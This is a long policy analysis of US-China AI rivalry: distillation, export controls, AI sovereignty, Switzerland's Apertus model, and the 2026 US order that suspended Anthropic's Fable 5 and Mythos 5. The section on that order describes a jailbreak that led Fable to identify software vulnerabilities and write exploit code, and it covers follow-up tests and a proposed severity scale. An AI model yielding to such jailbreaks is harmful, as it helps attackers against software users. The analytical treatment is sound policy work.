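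The economic case starts from the cost of training. Dean Ball worries that free models deter investment, a concern that applies to open models from any country. The specific complaint about Chinese models is that their developers copied part of what they are giving away. CNAS (2026) describes American spending on AI as a bet that each advance will earn enough to fund the next, and argues that Chinese companies are undermining that bet through theft as well as ordinary competition.

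Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, explains how this freeriding distorts the market. American companies pay to advance the frontier. Chinese companies obtain some of the results through fraud, release them for free and undercut the Americans wherever customers care most about price. State subsidies then help them keep those customers. His main example is Moonshot. By February 2026, Anthropic had traced more than 3.4 million exchanges with its models to the company, which had used hundreds of fake accounts.

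The size of the distortion depends on how much of a Chinese model's ability came from copying and how much American revenue was lost as a result. Fedasiuk estimates neither, though he thinks Washington exaggerates the role of copying. DeepSeek's R1, for example, owed its efficiency mainly to a change in how the company trained it. CNAS mentions that Kimi K3 has identified itself as Claude, which suggests that its training data included Claude's outputs but doesn't show how much they helped.

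Fedasiuk proposes four remedies:

1. An independent body should verify accusations of distillation by fraud, since the evidence so far has come from the companies making them.
2. The government should sanction developers who used fake accounts and evasion, but leave alone those who trained on the open internet or on models meant for reuse.
3. AI services should disclose which base model they use and where they process data.
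4. The government should support American open models with compute and advance purchases.

The last of these is a policy of spreading models, and many defenders of open weights accept something close to the second. The open letter that Microsoft posted in July also called for targeted legal action against unlawful copying and opposed "sweeping restrictions" on distillation.

McGuire would go much further. He wants the Commerce Department to stop American businesses from dealing with Chinese AI companies and American cloud providers from hosting Chinese models. He would also use export controls to stop anyone in the world from running Chinese models on American AI chips. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes a slower route. The government would first test Chinese models and publish the results, then set standards, and only then restrict hosting. Without published evidence,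 a ban would look arbitrary to allied governments.

### How withholding helps a rival's free models

The two policies clashed over the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so Americans lost the models too. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the 18-day shutdown helped Chinese developers and showed that the US government had in effect found a kill switch.

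In the Lawfare essay *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) describe how other suppliers responded. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under an MIT licence and advertised it as a model without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. The Japanese developer Sakana promoted its model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

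Graylin and Rosenwasser think none of this was a coincidence. But training a model takes much longer than a day, so the order probably affected the timing and advertising more than the decision to build. The episode is also better evidence of what sellers did than of how many customers switched. Still, a foreign company choosing a supplier that month had a new reason to prefer weights it could keep.

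McGuire's proposal for chips could have a similar effect. Suppose a hospital in Indonesia runs Qwen on Nvidia chips. If American law forbade this, the hospital could change its model, or it could buy its next chips from Huawei. The first outcome would help American models, but the second would work against the Action Plan's aim of spreading American hardware.

One argument for selling chips to China is that it keeps Chinese companies dependent on American designs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* found in February 2026 that sales of Nvidia's H200 chips helped Chinese developers in the short term but did not appear to be slowing China's move to its own hardware. If China will replace American chips in any case, selling them gives the United States less influence than supporters hope, and refusing to sell them gives up less.

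The conflict is therefore sharper over models than over chips. Amodei would withhold chips while leaving open weights legal, and Just Security argues for openness while keeping some hardware controls. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported in July that the administration seemed to want a similar compromise, preserving open development while threatening Chinese companies with sanctions over covert distillation. Officials have no such easy compromise when they withhold a hosted American model, because the customers who lose access may include allies that the Action Plan hopes to attract.

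### Is denial a fallacy?

Graylin and Rosenwasser think the strategy of denial rests on a fallacy. They argue that the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed after three years of tightening chip controls. The controls may even have helped narrow it by forcing Chinese companies to develop cheaper methods and then give the results away. Denial also hurts American developers, since up to 70% of the technical staff at leading laboratories were born abroad and a ban on foreign nationals would shut many of them out of their own company's models. And it can't weaken China's strengths in manufacturing, batteries and rare earths. China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earth supply.

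According to another essay in Lawfare, tighter controls make Chinese companies more dependent on their government for resources, and so more willing to follow its priorities.

In the best reply, McGuire argues that Chinese developers have kept up by evading the controls, so their progress shows the need for better enforcement. According to the White House, Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, using data it had obtained illicitly from American developers. McGuire estimates that China is six to eight months behind even with this help, and he thinks it is becoming more reliant on American technology. He also argues that a larger lead would give the United States time to regulate AI safely. With China close behind, a president might have to choose between restraining dangerous American systems and staying ahead.

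This argument answers the claim that controls have already failed, but it doesn't show that stricter controls would work. A narrowing gap is weak evidence against controls, because it might have narrowed faster without them. It is equally hard to know how far China would fall behind if smuggling stopped. McGuire's estimate of the gap may also be too high for general ability. He cites an official assessment that put K3 about six months behind in cybersecurity, where open models trail by more.

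### Why they think neutrality was never available

People in both camps doubt that access could ever have been neutral, partly because every developer answers to some government. Just Security cites the 2024 American ban on Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. The Commerce Department decided that the software posed an unacceptable risk, however well it worked, because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. The argument is strong for hosted models and for software that its maker keeps updating, but weaker for weights on a user's own machine, which nobody in Beijing can alter.

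Another reason for this view is that governments were shaping the market long before they considered restricting models. Fedasiuk compares China's support for its AI companies to its subsidies for steel, solar panels and shipbuilding. He argues that when one country pays to win customers, another that treats everyone alike is conceding them. The United States was already deciding which countries could buy its best chips.

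The choice of what to test can be political too. The standards proposed in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* would apply to American and foreign models alike, but they would include a test for "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary", which an American model that repeated Washington's views would easily pass.

These arguments show that neither suppliers nor governments are neutral, but a published test of hacking ability could still treat Moonshot and Meta alike.

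### Findings that would change their minds

Evidence that users switch easily whenever a better model appears would most weaken the case for spreading American models. Competing for adoption would make little sense if years of widespread use brought neither sales nor influence over standards. Sharma suggests watching whether adapted models, tools and trained engineers build up around Chinese model families faster than users can move away, and whether Southeast Asian developers stop mixing American and Chinese models. If they keep mixing them, competing for adoption has much less to offer either country.

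Amodei's case for withholding chips depends on a prediction that would fail if a Chinese developer overtook the best American models using chips made in China. McGuire predicted in the summer of 2026 that the American lead would grow within a year. If it shrank, he could still blame smuggling, so a fair test would need estimates of how much compute Chinese developers had used and where they got it. If enforcement tightened and the gap then widened, that would count against Graylin and Rosenwasser's view.

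## The view from countries that depend on other countries' models

Most countries neither train leading models nor make the chips that run them, so they have to plan for what suppliers will do rather than what suppliers ought to do. Many of their officials and analysts assume that American and Chinese companies will follow their own governments in a dispute, and want importing countries to make sure they cannot be cut off because of any one supplier's politics.

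This aim is usually called AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to keep using and adapting AI when a foreign supplier or government objects. Politicians also use the phrase for national data centres and local-language chatbots, among other things. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a workshop that Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held on 17 June 2026, suggests "AI agency" as a better name, since few people think complete self-sufficiency is feasible. Boston Global Forum's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) summarises an essay in which Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS warn Washington that many countries would rather define sovereignty for themselves than accept an American definition.

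The workshop met during the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the memo, people abroad worried less about the models' dangerous abilities than about Washington's "kill switch". Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quoted Saif Khan, a speaker at a CNAS panel that month, who expected much of the world to "at least on the margin, prefer Chinese open-weight models" to American frontier models.

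An Indian opinion piece, *Let's make China work for us, securely* (2026), explains why even a country on poor terms with China might use Chinese models. When an Indian bank builds on Claude or ChatGPT, a company under American jurisdiction processes every query. If the bank runs a Chinese open-weight model on Indian hardware, its queries stay in India and nobody in Beijing can switch the model off. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that if Europe adopted Chinese models uncritically, it would only replace one dependency with another. The two arguments are compatible, because a bank that controls its current copy of a model still depends on a Chinese company for the next version.

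### Hedging in practice

Suppose a health ministry uses AI to summarise patient records, translate letters and write software. The cheapest way to protect its access is to download open models from several countries and keep the files on its own machines. Nobody can then take those models away by closing a website or changing the terms of a later release. But the ministry still needs chips to run them, and they fall further behind newer models every month. Using models from several countries also means accepting some weaker ones, since the best American open-weight models trail the best Chinese ones. And because a model the ministry has never run is a poor backup, staff need to try each one on their own tasks and connect it to their own software before an emergency.

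The ministry can also fine-tune a model on its own language, laws and records, which gives it a model that suits local needs and staff who know how to repeat the work. It remains exposed if the developer of the original model stops publishing. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by consensusdrift, counts six national projects built wholly or partly on models from Mistral, a French company, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones. If Mistral didn't release the weights of its next model, these projects would keep what they had, but any successor would need a different base. They would then have to repeat the fine-tuning, because it doesn't carry over from one base to another. The training examples and tests can be reused, so they are worth more in the long run than the adapted model.

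For work that needs the best models, the ministry will probably have to buy hosted access. A second supplier protects it against an outage, a price rise or one company's refusal to serve it, though each added supplier also sees some of the ministry's data. Protection against government orders depends on where the suppliers are. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier has a one in ten chance in any year of having to cut the ministry off. The chance of losing both is one in a hundred if they answer to different governments and the risks are independent, but one in ten if both are American and any order from Washington covers both. Real cases fall somewhere in between. The June order went only to Anthropic, so a second American supplier would have helped that time.

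Some governments want suppliers to promise continued access, which the Stanford memo calls assured access. The memo casts doubt on American promises, because many countries don't see the United States as a credible long-term partner. Without trust, a promise matters less than the importer's ability to retaliate. An importer might be able to withhold critical minerals, cheap energy for data centres, access to a large market or valuable local data, but countries without such assets have little to bargain with. Even countries that have them may be able to use this leverage only once, because suppliers would then look elsewhere.

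The most expensive protection is a domestic model, or one that several countries pay for together. It gives a country a fallback if every foreign developer stops publishing, and it keeps people who know how to train a model employed. The country still needs chips, which it probably has to import, and the model will probably be worse than foreign ones. The Stanford memo finds that many national projects lack clear funding and technical expertise. Sharing the cost would help, and the memo discusses a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware, outside the American and Chinese systems. That would require middle powers to agree on standards and buy together. Each would be tempted to leave the expense to the others, and the US government might offer some of them separate deals to break up the group.

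A government can save a lot of money by deciding which tasks need a frontier model. The memo calls this distinction critical and says countries often leave it unresolved. An older open model may be adequate for translating appointment letters but not for finding flaws in hospital software before attackers with newer models do.

The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, recommends a selective version of this strategy. In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) advise India to keep using several countries' models without locking itself into either the American or the Chinese stack. They recommend building domestic capacity only where India could develop an advantage, and they name applications, data, designing hardware to run models on local devices, and fine-tuning for particular fields. They call this *atmashakti*, or self-strength, as distinct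 from full self-sufficiency. The list does not include a frontier model, so India would still rely on foreign base models. They accept that risk because they expect somebody to keep publishing such models.

### Apertus, a publicly funded model

Switzerland has trained its own model, Apertus. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and other institutions. The public paid for most of it. The ETH Board, which oversees the federal universities, helps fund the wider Swiss AI Initiative, and the team trained the model on Alps, the centre's supercomputer in Lugano. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus takes up a significant share of the country's public computing resources and that not everyone agrees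 with the allocation.

The Apertus team publishes far more than the model's weights. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) lists the training data, recipes, source code, logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training). The licence is the permissive Apache 2.0. With enough compute, another country could rebuild Apertus from scratch. AI Singapore, which runs Singapore's national model project, chose Apertus as the base for one version of its model partly because it needed to know exactly what the training data contained.

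The drawback of this openness is that it limits the developers' training data. They use public data that outsiders can check and that complies with copyright, while commercial companies often train on licensed or undisclosed material. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that giving up some data affects a model's performance and general capabilities.

The team released version 1.5 on 24 July 2026, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It trained the first version further, on another 4 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger. The extra training of the larger model took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Version 1.5 accepts images, can reason before it answers and handles up to 262,144 tokens at once, enough for a few hundred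 pages.

Apertus is still well short of the frontier. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products on Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. In the developers' own benchmarks, the original 70-billion-parameter model scored well behind other open-weight models of similar size, especially in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Version 1.5 has narrowed the gap, but Artificialy still finds it weaker than other open models at agentic work, where a model carries out a multi-step task by itself. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in the announcement by CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

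Users' experience depends heavily on the task. The canton of Ticino is moving its automated translation of administrative documents to Apertus. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* reports that Artificialy fine-tuned the smaller model for this work. The canton's migration office handles personal documents in many languages and must keep them private, and about 40% of the model's training data is in languages other than English. Liip, a Zurich agency, was less satisfied when it tried Apertus in a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city. Version 1.5 gave more useful answers than the previous version and more readily acknowledged when it lacked information. But it lagged on what Liip considers most important, whether the available sources support every part of an answer, and Liip has not yet used it for clients. Liip's assessment probably deserves more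 weight than Artificialy's praise, since Artificialy sells work based on the model.

Apertus had passed four million downloads on Hugging Face by September 2026. The project's community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derivative models. These counts are a better guide to use than downloads, but they are still small.

After careful testing, the imaginary health ministry could replace a foreign model with Apertus for translation and perhaps for some summaries, but not yet for programming. Apertus also maintains the ability to train the next version, due in 2027. But Alps runs on Nvidia chips, so even this model depends on American hardware.

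### Who could apply a common test

Importing countries must also judge whether imported models are safe, but few can test them properly. A common test would save them from relying on the developer's word, or on warnings from a government whose companies compete with the developer, but none of the new international bodies can impose such a test.

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. Its scientific panel on AI has 40 experts, who review existing research and publish a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and other interested groups, and the General Assembly scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can inspect a model, set a binding threshold or block a release. The panel might still make it easier to agree on a test, if its members can settle what current methods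 measure reliably. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) points out that without reliable measurements some judgements may be wrong, and that an open model that passes under a badly set threshold spreads around the world.

China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. Kotasthane and colleagues report that Xi Jinping announced it in July 2026 as a body of 29 countries and promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. Cooperation and training do not by themselves provide the power to test models. The Takshashila researchers think China might eventually use the organisation to reward its members with technical help, support for fine-tuning and evaluation, and partnerships on compute. Access would then depend on membership and would not be neutral. This is a forecast, and the organisation is too new for anyone to have confirmed it.

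The United States and China have also had an AI dialogue and an incident channel since September 2026. President Trump received Xi in Washington on 24 September. As the summit opened, Hedlin (2026) complained in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that what to do about open-weight models had received surprisingly little attention. The incident channel lets either government warn or question the other when something goes wrong, but it doesn't entitle either to test the other's models, and importing countries are not party to it.

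The European Commission has stronger powers than any of these bodies, since it can evaluate models and restrict their sale, but only in the EU. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes test results that any country can use, though it can't make anyone act on them. An importing country that wants a common test soon would probably do best to borrow from both.

Demand for such a test is also weak. The Stanford memo finds that debates about AI sovereignty rarely concern cyberattacks, biological weapons or AI systems that escape control. Many governments see these dangers as remote and worry more about jobs, dependence and foreign companies' market power. The memo suggests that Washington could offer assured access to frontier models in exchange for safety and security commitments. That might give importers a reason to adopt tests, but it would also let the supplier set the terms.

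### If the great powers stop publishing

Keeping and adapting open models works only while somebody publishes good ones. Critics of hedging can object that it still leaves countries dependent on the United States and China, since either government could end the supply.

The objection became more pressing on 16 October 2026, when China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but not API access. Importing countries could therefore lose access to models they can download and keep, while China could still offer them hosted models that it can switch off.

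Chilukuri's essay for CNAS that month, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, treats the draft as a sign that Beijing may be turning away from its long support for open weights, which would affect AI sovereignty elsewhere. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, had already predicted that China's most powerful models would not stay freely downloadable. Catherine Thorbecke takes a middle view in her Straits Times column, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), arguing that Beijing is not stopping the release of open models now but is making clear that it can.

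So far the releases have continued. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, and that Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Still, these companies now have to consider that Beijing could refuse permission. Kotasthane and colleagues had predicted in August that restrictions would begin around late 2028, but Beijing published its draft ten weeks after that prediction.

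In *Where the Weight Lies*, a November essay for Lawfare, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. The effect on an importing country would depend largely on when the ban came. Existing services would keep running on saved copies of today's models, but the country would be cut off from later models, so it would have some time to find another source.

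The Takshashila researchers expect developers elsewhere to "pick up the baton" if China stops releasing open-weight models, because Chinese companies have already shown what is possible. But the harm from a ban would depend on how long others took to fill the gap, which the researchers call the compensation delay. If it were a few months, China would lose users and gain little leverage. If it were 12 to 18 months, China could bargain hard, especially with developing countries that had built on its models.

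Some compare AI with solar panels, which China kept exporting without restriction because its manufacturers needed foreign sales. Alibaba has a similar reason to keep publishing its models, since developers who use them for free often rent its machines. But they concede that AI users need updates, while a solar panel keeps generating power whatever its supplier does.

Recent measurements suggest that the best American open model was 84 days behind the best Chinese one in general ability in early December 2026. If Chinese releases had stopped then and American developers had kept up their pace, the gap would have closed in about three months. That estimate assumes American companies would keep releasing open models, but they would have less reason to without Chinese competition, and the US government could forbid it.

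If both countries stopped releasing open weights, importers would have to rely on the copies they had saved, on Mistral and on public projects such as Apertus. These fallbacks would preserve a basic service at best. A health ministry could keep translating letters for years with the models it had, but its programmers and network defenders would feel the lack of new models within months.

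## American controls on access to models and what decided them

The American record since January 2025 gives some evidence that a government may abandon a technical test it has adopted, or may restrict a model for other reasons and call those reasons technical. The Biden administration published a numerical threshold for controlling model weights, and the Trump administration dropped it before any company had to comply. Thirteen months later, the Trump administration restricted two models by private letter, and both models went offline the same evening.

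### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025) in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. Most of it concerned chips, but it also added an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models.

The control applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), so a developer couldn't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

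Whether a company needed a licence also depended on where it had its headquarters. As BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains, companies from the United States and certain allied countries could move controlled weights without one, except to countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. For other recipients, BIS would generally apply a presumption of denial, according to Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025). Alliances therefore largely determined who could have the models covered by the rule's compute threshold. For example, a British company could have kept such weights in a secure data centre in Brazil, while a Brazilian company doing the same would have needed a licence that BIS would normally refuse.

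Published weights were exempt from the controls, partly because the export regulations don't cover material that anyone may copy and share. BIS could have tried to write an exception to that exclusion, as it had for some encryption software. Milbank attributes the decision to the government's "present assessment of the balance of risks and benefits", which left room for a different decision later. NTIA had reached much the same view six months earlier.

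BIS applied similar reasoning to closed models. If a closed model was less powerful than the best open one, its weights needed no licence even if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a better model. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out that the threshold would rise as open models improved. If the most advanced open model had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a company could have exported a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ without a licence. It could also have built a closed model on top of an open one without triggering the control, provided the added training used no more than a quarter of the compute behind the most advanced open model, or 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations in this example. As ArentFox Schiff describes the terms, it did not matter who had published the open model, so a Chinese release could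 have allowed American companies to export weights that would otherwise have needed a licence.

This put the idea of marginal risk into regulation, and it was technically coherent. But it also let a developer escape the control by publishing its weights, which would have made them available to the countries BIS wanted to keep them from.

Hosted access also stayed open. The conditions that BIS (2025) set for approved data centres abroad allowed operators to offer API access to models unless the government placed equivalent limits on computing inside the United States. The Commerce Department took a very different view of hosted access in 2026.

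The Commerce Department began to rescind the AI Diffusion rule on 13 May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. The department told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and planned a formal notice and a replacement, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). In a statement quoted by Just Security, it objected that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. Neither objection addresses whether 10²⁶ operations is a good measure of danger.

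Lawyers still describe the rule's status differently. Harvard Law Review treats it as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, the requirement never took effect, so nobody knows whether BIS would have applied the threshold evenly.

### The order to Anthropic

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between the government and AI developers on the release of frontier models. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

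The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that takes effect at once and needs no public consultation. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to Lawfare, but those usually concerned particular buyers. This one covered everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

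Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, and its customers had to work out where they were using the models. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check for indirect use, because a sales platform or coding tool might send a foreign employee's request to Fable without the employee choosing that model.

### The finding behind the order

Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The researchers had used prompts to get Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

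Anthropic accepted that the method worked but disputed its importance. It first described the vulnerabilities it had seen as minor and already known. It also argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Many models less capable than Fable found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. These results suggest that, in the cases Amazon reported, Fable added almost nothing to what attackers could already do with other models, which the order did not restrict.

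But these tests came from the company that wanted the order lifted, and they covered only the answers in Amazon's report. A more persistent attacker might have used the same method to get output that only Mythos could produce, which was presumably what the government feared. Anthropic says the method exposed no such ability. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That would be a remarkable judgement from inside the department that had issued the order, but the public knows of it through Anthropic.

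The government published neither the order nor its reasons at the time, and the text became public only when Bloomberg obtained it four days later. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask for the technical evaluations behind the decision (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked questions that a published test would largely have answered: whether the worrying capability was unique to one developer, whether the department had tested other models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the order.

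Part of the trouble was that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The current proposal scores a jailbreak on four things:

1. how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker models;
2. how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
3. how little skill and effort an attacker needs to make use of it;
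4. how easily someone could find or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the third, since Anthropic described it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Officials could use such a scale to explain why they had acted against one model and not another, though the companies under scrutiny would have largely written it themselves.

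### Approved partners, then everyone

Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on 26 June. Anthropic could now give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, and to their foreign employees, without a licence. Its own foreign staff could use the model again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 American institutions, among them major companies and government agencies. Whether an Indian engineer could use Mythos therefore depended on their employer, not their qualifications. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

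Fable stayed offline, although it had the stronger safeguards. That order of events makes sense, because a jailbreak matters less when the government trusts the model's users. But it made access depend on a judgement about users, and the government didn't publish the criteria.

The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

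Other conditions went well beyond that repair. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government and contribute to standards for later models. It also announced that it would give officials early access to its most advanced models, set aside compute for government research and create teams to work on shared priorities. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Lutnick wrote that his department had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Although a better classifier might stop a jailbreak, it is hard to see how anyone would measure alignment with a country's interests.

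Concerns about China may have had more to do with the order than the jailbreak did. Semafor reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. Other anonymous sources suggested that officials feared a China-linked group would reach Mythos through the jailbreak, though The Next Web treats this claim as unconfirmed. Either concern would help explain why Lutnick relied on a regulation about foreign military intelligence, but not why he cut off access for every foreigner.

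### OpenAI and the suspicion of retaliation

Many people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the June order as a continuation of this treatment. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

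Anthropic challenged the designation in federal court. The judge called the record the government had submitted to justify its actions "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). That remark gives the suspicion a little support, but it concerns the measures of February and March, not the Commerce Department's order.

But Anthropic was not the only company whose newest model the administration wanted to restrict. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners. DW reports that the government had asked it to limit the release to vetted partners. OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

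The administration sent OpenAI a request before its release but sent Anthropic an order after its release. This difference may have an innocent explanation. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily, and Axios reports the administration's complaint that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. If these accounts are right, Anthropic got an order because it had turned down a request. The administration's hostility to the company could still have affected how quickly it moved from a request to an order, and how broad it made the order.

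### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The order's legality depended partly on whether the models were controlled "technology", which in export law means information required to develop, produce or use something. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had apparently never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Lutnick's letter also did not identify any controlled product that people needed Fable or Mythos to develop, produce or use.

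The department also had to treat access to a model as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Cloud companies relied on those opinions, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked that power.

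Harvard Law Review adds a comparison with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes reverse-engineer source code from it, but the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States expressly exclude object code. Distillation is also an indirect way to recover something the provider has kept private, so the essay finds no reason to treat it more strictly. The department could reply that distillation works much better than reverse engineering, and Anthropic's complaint about Moonshot would support that argument.

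Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested instead that each answer from a model might count as technology. If a model's answer explained to a foreign user how to build a controlled item, it would contain the kind of information the regulations cover, and the user would clearly have received it. But this theory would justify controls only on certain answers, and Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole.

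The order's worldwide reach was another weakness. The regulation that Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence uses and users in listed countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave that concern a factual basis, but finds no precedent for applying the regulation to every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The government withdrew the order a week later, which removed much of the case's urgency before the legal question was resolved.

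Published weights clearly count as technology under export law but are exempt because they are public. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos* describes what crosses the border with a hosted model as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". The government's June 2026 restriction therefore applied to hosted access, which export law covers less clearly.

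Hosted models are practical to control because a provider can switch them off the same day. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a developer has published weights, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. WilmerHale notes that whether an open-weight model escaped the Diffusion Rule depended partly on its licence, and a licence that forbids users to redistribute the weights might bring the model back under control.

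BIS could make its controls on models more predictable without a new law. Mayer Brown suggests that the agency could use an existing category, for items that aren't yet on the main control list, to publish the technical features that worry it. Developers would then know in advance which models were likely to need a licence. This would be closer to a technical test than a private letter is, though it would not settle whether hosted access is an export.

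### Restrictions on Chinese models

American restrictions on Chinese models depend mostly on who made the models. Within two weeks of R1's release in January 2025, the US Navy had told its personnel not to use DeepSeek and Texas had banned it from state devices. New York and Virginia soon did the same. These early bans were largely a response to DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to China. That security concern is reasonable, but it has little to do with the model's capabilities and doesn't apply when people run the weights on their own machines.

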